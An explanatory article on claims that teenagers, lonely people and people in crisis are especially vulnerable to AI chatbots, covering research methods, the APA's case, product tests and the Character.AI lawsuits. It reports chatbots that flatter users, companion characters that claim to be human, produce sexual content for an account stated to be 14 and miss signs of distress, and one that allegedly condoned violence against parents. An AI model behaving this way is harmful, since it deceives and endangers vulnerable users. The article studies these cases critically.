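# Claims that adolescents and other groups are especially vulnerable to AI influence

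## What "especially vulnerable" means and how it can be tested

People use AI chatbots for homework, office work and search, and many also use them for company and comfort. Psychologists' associations, child-safety campaigners, bereaved families and regulators argue that these conversations influence some people more than others, above all minors, lonely people and people in a mental-health crisis. In this debate, AI influence means any change in a person's beliefs, feelings, attachments or actions that comes from talking with an AI system. This includes persuasion towards a stated view and growing attachment to the chatbot.

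The debate concerns two sorts of product. A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used as a friend, partner or confidant, such as a Character.AI or Replika character. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, serves many tasks, though people may also use it for emotional support. The two categories overlap. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey report from the US child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, counted ChatGPT as a companion whenever a teenager used it as one. California's *SB243*, a law on companion chatbots, covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", regardless of how their makers market them.

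AI use is now common among young people. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 that Common Sense Media published in October 2026. In the survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly.

The American Medical Association calls children and adolescents "more vulnerable to influence", and Common Sense Media, after testing companion products, recommended that nobody under 18 use them. The American Psychological Association warns in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) that chatbots could be an "unhealthy substitute for human connection" for lonely people. It also considers chatbots unreliable with users in crisis, and bereaved families make the same argument in their lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission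 (FTC) has opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that focuses on children and teenagers.

### Four claims in one word

"Vulnerable" can mean that a group uses chatbots more, that the same conversation changes its members more, that the same change harms them more, or that they understand less of what they are agreeing to. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

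**Exposure** is how much, and for what purposes, a group uses chatbots. Surveys and companies' usage logs can measure it directly. The results do not always match the public worry about minors. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Sixteen per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. When Pew put similar questions to adults in February 2026, 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30 the share was one in five, as Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows. On this measure young adults are more exposed than minors. (Some of them still count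 as adolescents for the American Psychological Association, which uses the word for people aged about 10 to 25; the law usually protects people under 18.)

Exposure figures also vary with how the question is worded. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers had used a companion at least once. Its broad definition of companions, which includes assistants, probably explains part of the difference from Pew's 12% and 16%.

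A 25-year-old who talks to a chatbot every week about a break-up is more exposed than a 60-year-old who never uses one. That does not mean the same conversation would change or hurt the younger person more, or that they understand the terms of use less well.

**Susceptibility** is how much the same contact with a chatbot changes a person. Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two equally good pairs of headphones to teenagers and their parents, in the same words, and more of the teenagers switch to the recommended pair. The teenagers are more susceptible, even though both groups had the same exposure, nobody was harmed, and everybody understood what was happening. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes a claim of this type from an earlier American Psychological Association advisory, which said that young people are likely to have heightened "susceptibility to, influence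 from AI-generated characters". To support this claim, researchers have to give the same chatbot to young people and adults, withhold it from comparable people in both groups, and compare the effects.

Surveys cannot test whether a group is especially vulnerable, although people often use them for this. The JED Foundation, a US mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and reported a greater history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI more. If the second explanation fully accounts for the results, the survey found only a difference in exposure to AI.

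**Severity** is how much damage a given change does. Suppose a chatbot talks two adults into skipping lunch, and one of them takes insulin. They used the chatbot equally, changed their behaviour equally, and both understood the product, but only the one who takes insulin is in danger. Much of the argument that people in crisis are especially vulnerable is about severity, because a reply that would annoy one user could endanger another.

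One version of the argument about teenagers also concerns severity. *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, from ASU News, reports on work by the psychologist Thao Ha and her co-authors. They argue that people learn to handle conflict and set boundaries in adolescence, so talking to a chatbot instead of a friend may deprive a teenager of practice that an adult has already had. To test severity, researchers have to follow people after such a change and measure how much it harms them. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of digital interactions, which should help to show when harm occurs. Showing that teenagers lose *more* than adults would also require a comparison group of adults who had replaced as many conversations.

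**Capacity for consent** is how well a person can understand and agree to the terms and risks of a product. A ten-year-old who asks an assistant about volcanoes once a month may be no easier to sway than her father and may come to no harm, but she still cannot weigh up what the company will do with her messages. Comprehension tests provide evidence about this capacity. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 71% knew that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, but only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. The survey included no adults, and many adults might not know the second fact either, so it is incomplete evidence that children understand less than adults do.

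The harm to a group is roughly proportional to the product of its exposure, its susceptibility and the severity of the damage. A group with ordinary susceptibility but twice the exposure and twice the severity would then suffer four times the harm. Campaigners can therefore have a good case for protecting a group even if its members are no easier to influence than anyone else. But different problems call for different remedies. Limits on use address exposure, crisis protocols address severity, and parental permission addresses consent. Banning a conversational style for one group alone makes most sense if that group is more susceptible to that style.

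### The test for special susceptibility

Suppose researchers recruit distressed people and a comparison group, and within each group assign half at random to use a chatbot and half to go without. They can then describe the results with one equation:

outcome = a + b(chatbot) + c(group) + d(chatbot × group)

"Chatbot" is 1 for people who received it and 0 for the rest. "Group" is 1 for distressed people and 0 for the others. Then *a* is the average score of people who aren't distressed and have no chatbot, *b* is the chatbot's effect on people who aren't distressed, and *c* is the gap between the groups when neither has a chatbot. The interaction effect, *d*, is the chatbot's effect on distressed people minus its effect on the others. If the outcome is something bad, special susceptibility means *d* is above zero.

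A hypothetical example shows how this differs from simply comparing users. The outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for how much a person relies on their phone for comfort.

| Invented data | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Effect of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Others | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The chatbot adds 10 points in each group, so *d* = 0. Among chatbot users, the distressed group is 20 points higher than the other group (60 against 40), but the same gap exists without the chatbot, so someone who looked only at chatbot users might wrongly conclude that chatbots affect distressed people more. If the 60 were 65, the effect on the distressed would be 15 points, the effect on the others would still be 10, and *d* would be 5.

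In the changed example, *b* is still 10, but the average effect across both groups is 12.5. People often confuse the two and so misjudge how large *d* is by comparison. The chatbot is randomly assigned but distress is not, so a positive *d* would show that the effect is larger among distressed people, but not that distress is the reason. The reason might instead be that distressed people are younger or more often live alone.

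Which group appears more affected also depends on the scale. In the original table both groups gain 10 points, but that is a rise of a fifth for the distressed group and a third for the others, so the others were affected more in proportional terms. If the distressed group had started at 95, near the top of the scale, the questionnaire could not have recorded a 10-point rise.

### Why a missing difference proves little

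When a study finds no significant *d*, it was usually too small to tell whether the groups respond alike.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, set out the arithmetic. Take N people, split equally between two groups and, within each group, between chatbot and no chatbot. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores, meaning their typical spread, within each of the four resulting cells. The average effect compares one half of the sample with the other. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

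√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, and it rests on four averages of N/4 people each. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times smaller in relation to its own noise. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample, so the researchers need 4², or 16, times as many people.

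In the invented example, *d* is 5 and the average effect is 12.5, which is less favourable still. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting *d*.

Most researchers choose a sample size that can detect the average effect. Gelman calculated that a study with an 80% chance of detecting that effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference in effect between groups that is half as large. If 1,000 such studies were run on a population in which the groups really do differ, about 900 would yield no significant difference. The other 100 would, on average, put the difference at more than three times its true size, because only unusually large estimates reach significance in a study that small. A surprising subgroup finding from a modest trial therefore deserves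 about as much suspicion as a null result.

The factor of 16 assumes groups of equal size, which is the most favorable case. If distressed people make up a tenth of the sample, the same algebra gives a factor of about 44, because the estimate for the small group is so imprecise. People in acute crisis will be a small share of almost any general sample.

Researchers can also mistakenly infer that two groups differ because an effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. Suppose a chatbot raises reliance by 12 points among lonely people and by 8 among others, each with a standard error of 5. The 12 is statistically significant and the 8 is not, so a researcher might conclude that chatbots affect only lonely people. But the difference between the effects is 4 points with a standard error of about 7, which is no evidence that the groups differ. Data Colada, a blog on research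 methods, lists this error among the reasons so many underpowered studies of interactions seem to succeed, along with splitting the sample in new ways until a significant result appears.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, and Gelman (2023) considers other sizes in a second post. If the effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the interaction equals the average effect and needs four times the sample. If it is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is as easy to detect as the average effect. A null result from a decent trial is therefore strong evidence against the claim that chatbots harm lonely people and leave everybody else unaffected, but weak evidence against the claim that they harm lonely people somewhat more. The confidence interval, the range of values for *d* that the data allow, is a better guide than the word "significant". An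 interval from −8 to 12 points, for example, is compatible with no difference and with a large one.

Pooling studies can help if the studies recorded who their participants were. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared persuasion by AI with persuasion by humans. They tested whether the results varied with the AI model, the design of the conversation and the topic. None of these factors was significant when tested alone, which they thought might be because there were few studies. The dataset classified participants only as "general population" or "educated".

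## The argument that adolescents are easier to influence

The best-known case that young people are more susceptible than adults comes from US psychologists. In June 2025 an expert panel set it out in the American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), a health advisory addressed to parents, schools, lawmakers and technology companies. Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a longer version that September, as the chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

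1. In adolescence, the brain's appetite for social reward matures before its capacity for self-control.
2. Chatbots supply approval constantly.
3. Adolescents have trouble telling simulated empathy from real understanding, so they trust it.
4. Adolescents are therefore more open to a chatbot's influence than adults are.

In the passage Gallagher quotes, the panel says cautiously that adolescents "may struggle" to recognise simulated empathy and are "likely" to trust AI characters more, especially those that pose as friends or mentors. Prinstein went further, telling the senators that relationships with chatbots are "disproportionally powerful for teens" and that lawmakers should act on this now, without waiting for long-term studies.

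### Reward before self-control

Prinstein describes two parts of the brain that develop at different speeds. The regions beneath the cortex that handle emotion and the craving for attention mature quickly from the start of puberty. The prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and impulse control, does not finish developing until the mid-20s. In between, he says, adolescents seek approval with "all gas pedal and weak brakes". Chatterjee (2025), in *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people*, reports an interview in which he expresses the same view, that unfinished brains make teenagers and young adults especially vulnerable to the pitfalls of AI.

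For this account he cites a paper on how teenagers' brains respond to "likes" on social media, a 2002 chapter on the growth of the prefrontal cortex, and a review of teenagers' sensitivity to social evaluation. These are reasonable sources for a claim about adolescence, but none of them is about chatbots. To apply them to chatbots, we have to assume that praise from a chatbot affects a teenager much as praise from classmates does. That may be true, but what teenagers crave is largely standing among their peers, which a chatbot cannot give them.

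Neuroscientists also disagree about the account itself. Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, argue that it lumps together different kinds of behaviour. Sensation-seeking does peak in adolescence, but they see it mostly as exploration by people who lack experience. Harmful impulsiveness is more typical of a minority of young people with weak self-control. When people know the risks, risk-taking declines steadily from childhood to adulthood. If they are right, people's inexperience with chatbots, which is also common among 50-year-olds, might matter more than how developed their prefrontal cortex is.

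Defenders of the two-speed model had already answered some of this. Shulman and colleagues (2016), in *The dual systems model*, reviewed the research since 2008 and concluded that sensitivity to reward rises into the late teens and then falls, while self-control improves gradually into early adulthood. Some dangerous behaviour peaks later than the model predicts, which they attributed to 20-year-olds having more chances to take risks than 14-year-olds.

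The model's supporters have qualified it. Steinberg and colleagues (2009), in *Are adolescents less mature than adults?*, tested people aged 10 to 30 and found that general reasoning ability reached adult levels at about 16, while impulse control and resistance to peer pressure kept developing for years. They were defending the APA against the charge that it had called adolescents mature in court cases about abortion but immature in cases about the death penalty. On their account, a 16-year-old can reason about as well as an adult when calm but still do worse when upset or among friends. This is consistent with the worry about a distressed teenager talking to an AI companion late at night. It is harder to reconcile, at least for older teenagers, with Prinstein's claim that most adolescents are not cognitively developed enough to give informed consent to data collection.

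If the argument rests on the brain maturing in the mid-20s, it also applies to university students and young parents, yet most of the proposed protections stop at 18. The advisory covers ages 10 to 25, but Kaminske notes in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* that it cautions that adolescents differ from one another.

### Approval and trust

The claim that chatbots flatter their users has direct support. Prinstein cites a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users regardless of the merits. But that paper is about how models behave, and they flatter adults too, so it cannot support the second half of his sentence, which is about disproportionate power over teenagers.

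Prinstein also describes a cycle in which a teenager who is bad at friendship retreats to a chatbot that never objects, gets less practice with people, suffers another rejection and retreats again. This is plausible, but his evidence for it is thin. He says some research with adults finds that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term, while other work that followed people over time finds that they make it worse. For adolescents, he has only one-time surveys in which those who use AI for companionship are lonelier, and loneliness could as easily be the cause of that use as the result. His source is an unpublished manuscript about young adults, who count as adolescents on the APA's definition but may be a poor guide to 13-year-olds. He also cites an unpublished manuscript for his figure that companionship apps make up over 40% of the AI apps children use, which is evidence only of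 exposure. Prinstein discloses in a footnote that several of his sources are preprints or preliminary data.

The strongest statement in Prinstein's testimony is that "emerging research" suggests children and adolescents are more likely to trust information from AI than from their own parents and teachers, and more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults. If true, this would come close to showing special susceptibility. He cites *A longitudinal investigation of adolescent social media use and mental health*, by Maes, Maheux and Telzer, and a set of recommendations by Masten and Cicchetti for parents and early childhood educators, in a collection about learning in the first eight years of life. Judging by their titles, neither work measured how much teenagers trust chatbots or compared that with their trust in parents. They are the wrong references for the claim, though it might still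 be correct.

In the previous sentence, Prinstein says that "children, adolescents, and even adults" believe a chatbot's answer is more accurate than other information online. So by his own account, misplaced trust is common at all ages, and the argument needs evidence that teenagers have more of it.

A survey by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital found that most US teenagers describe the chatbot they use often as "unbiased", while fewer than half of Brazilian and French teenagers do. Brains presumably mature at much the same rate in all three countries, so something other than brain development must account for a good part of this kind of trust. Lessons about AI don't obviously explain the difference, because most teenagers in both the US and Brazil had received some, while fewer had in France.

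Prinstein also raises a concern that does not depend on neuroscience. Parents have at least some idea of what happens on social media because they use it themselves, but many have never tried the chatbots their children talk to. A teenager may therefore get less help noticing that something has gone wrong. This could make the same conversation more harmful to a 14-year-old than to an adult, even if both found it equally persuasive.

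### Acting before the long-term studies

Prinstein told the subcommittee that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act" because decades of research on adolescent development already show where the dangers lie. He compared AI with social media, where in his view a lack of regulation let platforms harm young people. In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist who sat on the APA's panel similarly says that "we are still learning" but that parents should start talking to their children about AI now. Nesi's *What should we do about kids and AI?* goes through the panel's ten recommendations. The last is to fund research on how AI affects adolescents, so the panel's members evidently do not think the matter is settled.

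A precaution needs less evidence if it imposes only a small burden. Most of what Prinstein asks Congress for would burden users fairly little. He wants chatbots to disclose persistently that they are not human, the most protective privacy settings to be the default for young people, and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. These measures would be worth having even if teenagers were no more susceptible than their parents, and some would benefit adults too. He also asks for independent testing, before release, of systems that children may use. This would cost companies more, but it would produce some of the evidence now missing.

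The precautionary argument can justify acting under uncertainty, but it does not establish which action to take. A complete ban on chatbots for minors would take away whatever comfort or practice some isolated teenagers get from them, so its supporters need some idea of how large the harm is and whether milder measures would prevent it.

### What the product tests measured

Common Sense Media recommends banning AI companions for minors and bases its case largely on its own tests of the products. It ran the tests with Brainstorm, a mental-health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, and published the results in *AI Companions Decoded* in April 2025. The tested products included companions from Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Snapchat, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots*. Common Sense Media rated social AI companions as a class "Unacceptable" for anyone under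 18.

For Common Sense Media's report on Character.AI, *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), testers set up accounts modelled on teenagers and on adults, then talked to characters by text and voice. They tried to elicit harmful behaviour, including sexual misconduct, manipulation, verbal abuse, misinformation and encouragement of self-harm. Reviewers then rated the product against eight principles, judging the risk unacceptable on three (keeping children safe, effectiveness and support for human connection), high on four and moderate on one.

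The chatbots refused many sexual prompts from the teenage accounts. But testers still obtained sexual content from both teenage and adult accounts, and some found that the safeguards seemed to disappear in voice mode. In one voice conversation, a character engaged in sexual behaviour with an account whose user had said they were 14. Character.AI relied on users to report their own age. The company told The Markup that it took safety seriously and had added a feature to detect and prevent conversations about self-harm. The maker of Nomi said its product was not for under-18s.

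In a second round of tests, reported in November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) tested the general-purpose assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It used teenage accounts and switched on teenage protections where they existed. The assistants had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but they did worse when signs of illness emerged gradually, as they usually would in life. Common Sense Media used the term "missed breadcrumbs" for cases where an assistant overlooked clear signs of distress, settled on a physical explanation or went off on a tangent. The conditions tested included anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Safeguards that worked reasonably well for a single message weakened badly over long conversations. Common Sense Media judged the assistants "fundamentally unsafe" for teenagers' mental-health support.

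This is good evidence about what the products would say in 2025 to someone who presented as a teenager. A company that markets a companion to 14-year-olds cannot dismiss a sexual conversation with an account registered to a 14-year-old, whether or not teenagers are more suggestible than adults. But the testers were not teenagers, and nobody measured a change in anyone's beliefs, feelings or behaviour. Common Sense Media repeats the developmental argument when it writes that rapid changes in the brain make teenagers "more susceptible to the harms" of companions, but its tests provide no further evidence for that argument. Adult accounts could obtain much of the same material, which suggests, if anything, a problem with the product for users of all ages.

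The reviewers were stricter with evidence on the other side. The Markup reports that they discounted a Stanford study, which suggested Replika could help with loneliness, because its participants had used the chatbot for only a month. That objection is fair, but a month of use by real people is still better evidence of how users change than a product test.

### Experiments with children and adults

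*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018), which predates modern chatbots, tested whether robots could influence children's and adults' judgments. Participants judged which of several lines matched another in length after a group of small humanoid robots had unanimously given a wrong answer. Adults went along with a group of people in this task, but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine often went along with the robots, and their accuracy fell from 87% alone to 75% with the robots.

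This is the pattern one would expect if children were more susceptible to machines. It gives little support to the APA's explanation, though, because most children of that age have not reached puberty, when the mismatch between reward and self-control is supposed to begin. A disagreement about the length of a line is also very different from months of intimate conversation.

In the same year, Williams and colleagues published *"My doll says it's ok"*, a study of children's conformity to a talking doll. Prinstein cites it as a sign that a smart toy can sway children's moral judgments. The study had no adult comparison group, so it can't show whether children are easier to influence than adults.

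In a more recent experiment, *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children online, with the children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and matched them in length, at 175 and 179 words.

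In one conversation the chatbot uses a relational style, which expresses feeling and commitment. It says it is proud of the student and cares about them, and it promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other it uses a transparent style. It mentions that AI has no feelings, refers to research and to what many students experience, and gives similar advice to talk to the group.

Among the 253 children who chose one style or said both were equally good, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Among parents, the figures were 53.4% and 28.8%. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. Of all 284 children, about 60% chose the relational style. It was the most popular choice in both groups, but children chose it more often than parents did.

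The gap is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe the parents in one place as choosing a chatbot for their child and in another as choosing one for themselves. A mother who picks the plainer chatbot for her 12-year-old out of caution may find the warm one just as appealing herself.

The children also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Children's average rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
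|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The study's most useful result is that changing a chatbot's wording, with little change in its advice, made it feel considerably closer. The result for trust, which matters more for influence, is less certain. It was statistically significant in the main analysis, but Kim and colleagues do not list it among the effects that held up when they adjusted for things like earlier chatbot use and diagnoses. They also conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, because that difference was not significant. But the gap in the averages was larger for helpfulness than for trust, so I would not rely on that conclusion.

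 The safer reading is that the warm style clearly changed how close the chatbot felt and may have changed the rest.

Within the sample, younger children trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, but age explained only about 2% of the variation in trust and had no detectable link with how human the chatbot seemed. The sample covered only ages 11 to 15, so these results provide little evidence about how teenagers differ from adults.

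Kim and colleagues also looked at which children preferred which style. They used questionnaires on which 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents rated family relationships as poorer for children who preferred the relational chatbot than for those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9). The children who preferred the relational chatbot also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly, and the differences in social isolation between the groups were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

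The paper describes the children who preferred the relational style as "socially and emotionally vulnerable", which is a strong description given that their average anxiety was close to the norm. The unusual group was the one that preferred the transparent chatbot, about 35 children who were calmer than average. The finding is also a correlation, so it cannot show that unhappiness at home draws children to warm chatbots. Nor does preferring a style mean being changed by it, since a lonely child might like the warm chatbot best and still ignore its advice.

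The children in the study read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot once, in a survey of about 15 minutes, and did not talk to one themselves. The researchers did not measure any change in belief, behaviour or dependence. They acknowledge that their data "do not directly indicate emotional reliance on AI", and that distressed children might benefit from a supportive chatbot when they have little other help.

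The parents rated both chatbots on the same scales as their children, but the published analysis uses only the children's ratings. With the data they already have, the researchers could estimate the interaction effect by comparing how much the relational style raised closeness in each generation. The estimate would be imperfect, since a story about a school project means something different to a parent.

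## What lawsuits and regulators say about vulnerable users

Judges and legislators can act without experiments comparing teenagers with adults. A court decides whether a company wronged particular people, and a legislature may protect children because harm to them is more serious or because they cannot properly consent. Much of the legal action over chatbots therefore depends less than the public debate suggests on whether some groups are especially susceptible.

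### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that hers was the first wrongful-death suit in the country against an AI company over a suicide.

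Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) begins by alleging that developers give chatbots human qualities to blur fiction and reality. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*, the complaint also alleges that the company knew the app would harm a significant number of minors and deliberately targeted underage children.

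The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises the amended complaint. According to the complaint, Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the app, which was then rated for ages 12 and over. The characters wrote "Uhm" and appeared to pause to type, and many insisted they were real people when asked. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. The complaint also says that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the "maturity or neurological capacity" to understand that the character he loved was not real. The American Psychological Association makes a similar argument about adolescents in general.

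The complaint says that Garcia's son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew to his room and left his basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia testified that her son's death "was the result of prolonged abuse by AI chatbots". She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help. Her case relies partly on an ambiguous final exchange in which a character asked him to "come home".

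The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. Their main argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives users a right to receive what the characters write. They also argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply, and that they had no special relationship with Sewell that required them to prevent his suicide. None of these arguments depended on whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

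In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let every type of claim proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She ruled on three points that matter for later cases:

- **Speech.** The company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.
- **Product.** The app counted as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it.
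- **Duty.** Garcia had plausibly alleged that the company owed a duty of care, because it had released something that created a foreseeable risk it could control.

Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and her holding on products covered only part of what the app does. People often overstate this ruling. For example, Humanoid Liability, a website about legal liability for AI, says it established that chatbots are products and not protected speech.

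The legal scholar Eric Goldman thinks even that went too far. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its output to users. He adds that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks, so their absence cannot be a defect. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. Goldman's argument that design cannot be separated from content is harder to dismiss, because a design choice such as having a character claim to be human is still carried out in words.

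In December 2024, two Texas families also sued. One alleged that a chatbot character had told their 17-year-old, who has autism, that it understood why some children kill their parents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) lists suicides and encouragement of violence against relatives among the central claims against the company.

### What a trial would have had to prove

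Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and several others. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the suits as accusing the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The settlement came about four months before the deadline for gathering evidence in Garcia's case, so no jury judged her claims.

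The judge in the May ruling also did not find that the chatbot caused the death. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a legal claim. A settlement does not establish this either, since a company may settle to avoid expense, publicity or the risk of losing, whatever it believes about the facts.

At trial, Garcia would have had to show that her account was more likely true than not. The product claim required proof that the app was defective and that the defect caused her son's death. The failure-to-warn claim required proof that the missing warning caused his death, and she alleged that she would have kept him off the app had she known the dangers. The claim under Florida's consumer-protection law required proof that a deceptive or unfair practice caused actual damages.

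Causation would probably have been the hardest part of the case to prove. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, and his parents had confiscated his phone five days before he died. Garcia argues that the app caused the decline his parents were responding to, so neither fact refutes her account. But a jury would have had to use chat logs, medical records and expert testimony to judge what would have happened without the app. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages because the company called them trade secrets.

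Even a verdict for Garcia would not have shown that teenagers are easier to influence than adults, because her case concerned the chatbot's effect on one boy and had no comparison group. She did not need to show this to win, since courts generally hold a defendant responsible for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile.

One part of the case concerned only the capacity to consent. Garcia disaffirmed any contract her son had made with the company. The law generally allows this for minors because of their age, without requiring proof that a particular 14-year-old misunderstood the terms of use.

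### Limits on minors, and bankruptcy

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Announcing the change in October, it cited questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers even when content filters worked. The company acted as a precaution and did not concede that its product had harmed anyone. The change reduces minors' exposure to the app, provided the company can tell who is a minor.

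Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the decision to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and states that the company would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive gave the same explanation. The company did not separate the cost of the lawsuits from its other problems, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence of how strong the families' claims were.

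Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC has since won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International puts the cash part at $24.7 million in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As of 5 December 2026, the court has not approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

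The sale has become a dispute about children's data. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved in November to block it. They say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data. This answers much of the objection, but the accounts sold might still include that of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult, unless the company has since identified that user as a minor. The attorneys general do not need to show that the chats influenced anyone. A child who confided in a chatbot at 13 could hardly have agreed to a later sale of the conversation, and many adults would not have foreseen one either.

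### The federal inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders.

The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell users and parents about risks, how they enforce their own age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. In its announcement, the FTC suggested that human-like chatbots may lead some users, "especially children and teens", to trust and form relationships with them. It offered this claim about susceptibility as a reason to ask questions and presented no evidence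 for it.

An order under section 6(b) is therefore not an accusation, and sending one to these seven companies is not evidence that their products harmed children. Such studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

The FTC asked companies how they "measure, test, and monitor" negative impacts, and the answers could still be valuable to researchers. A company that tests a warmer style of chatbot on random samples of its users, and records their ages, already has most of what it needs to estimate whether the effect differs by age. Outside researchers rarely get such data. The answers might reveal whether any company has made this comparison.

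### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC by suing, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. Florida wants civil penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

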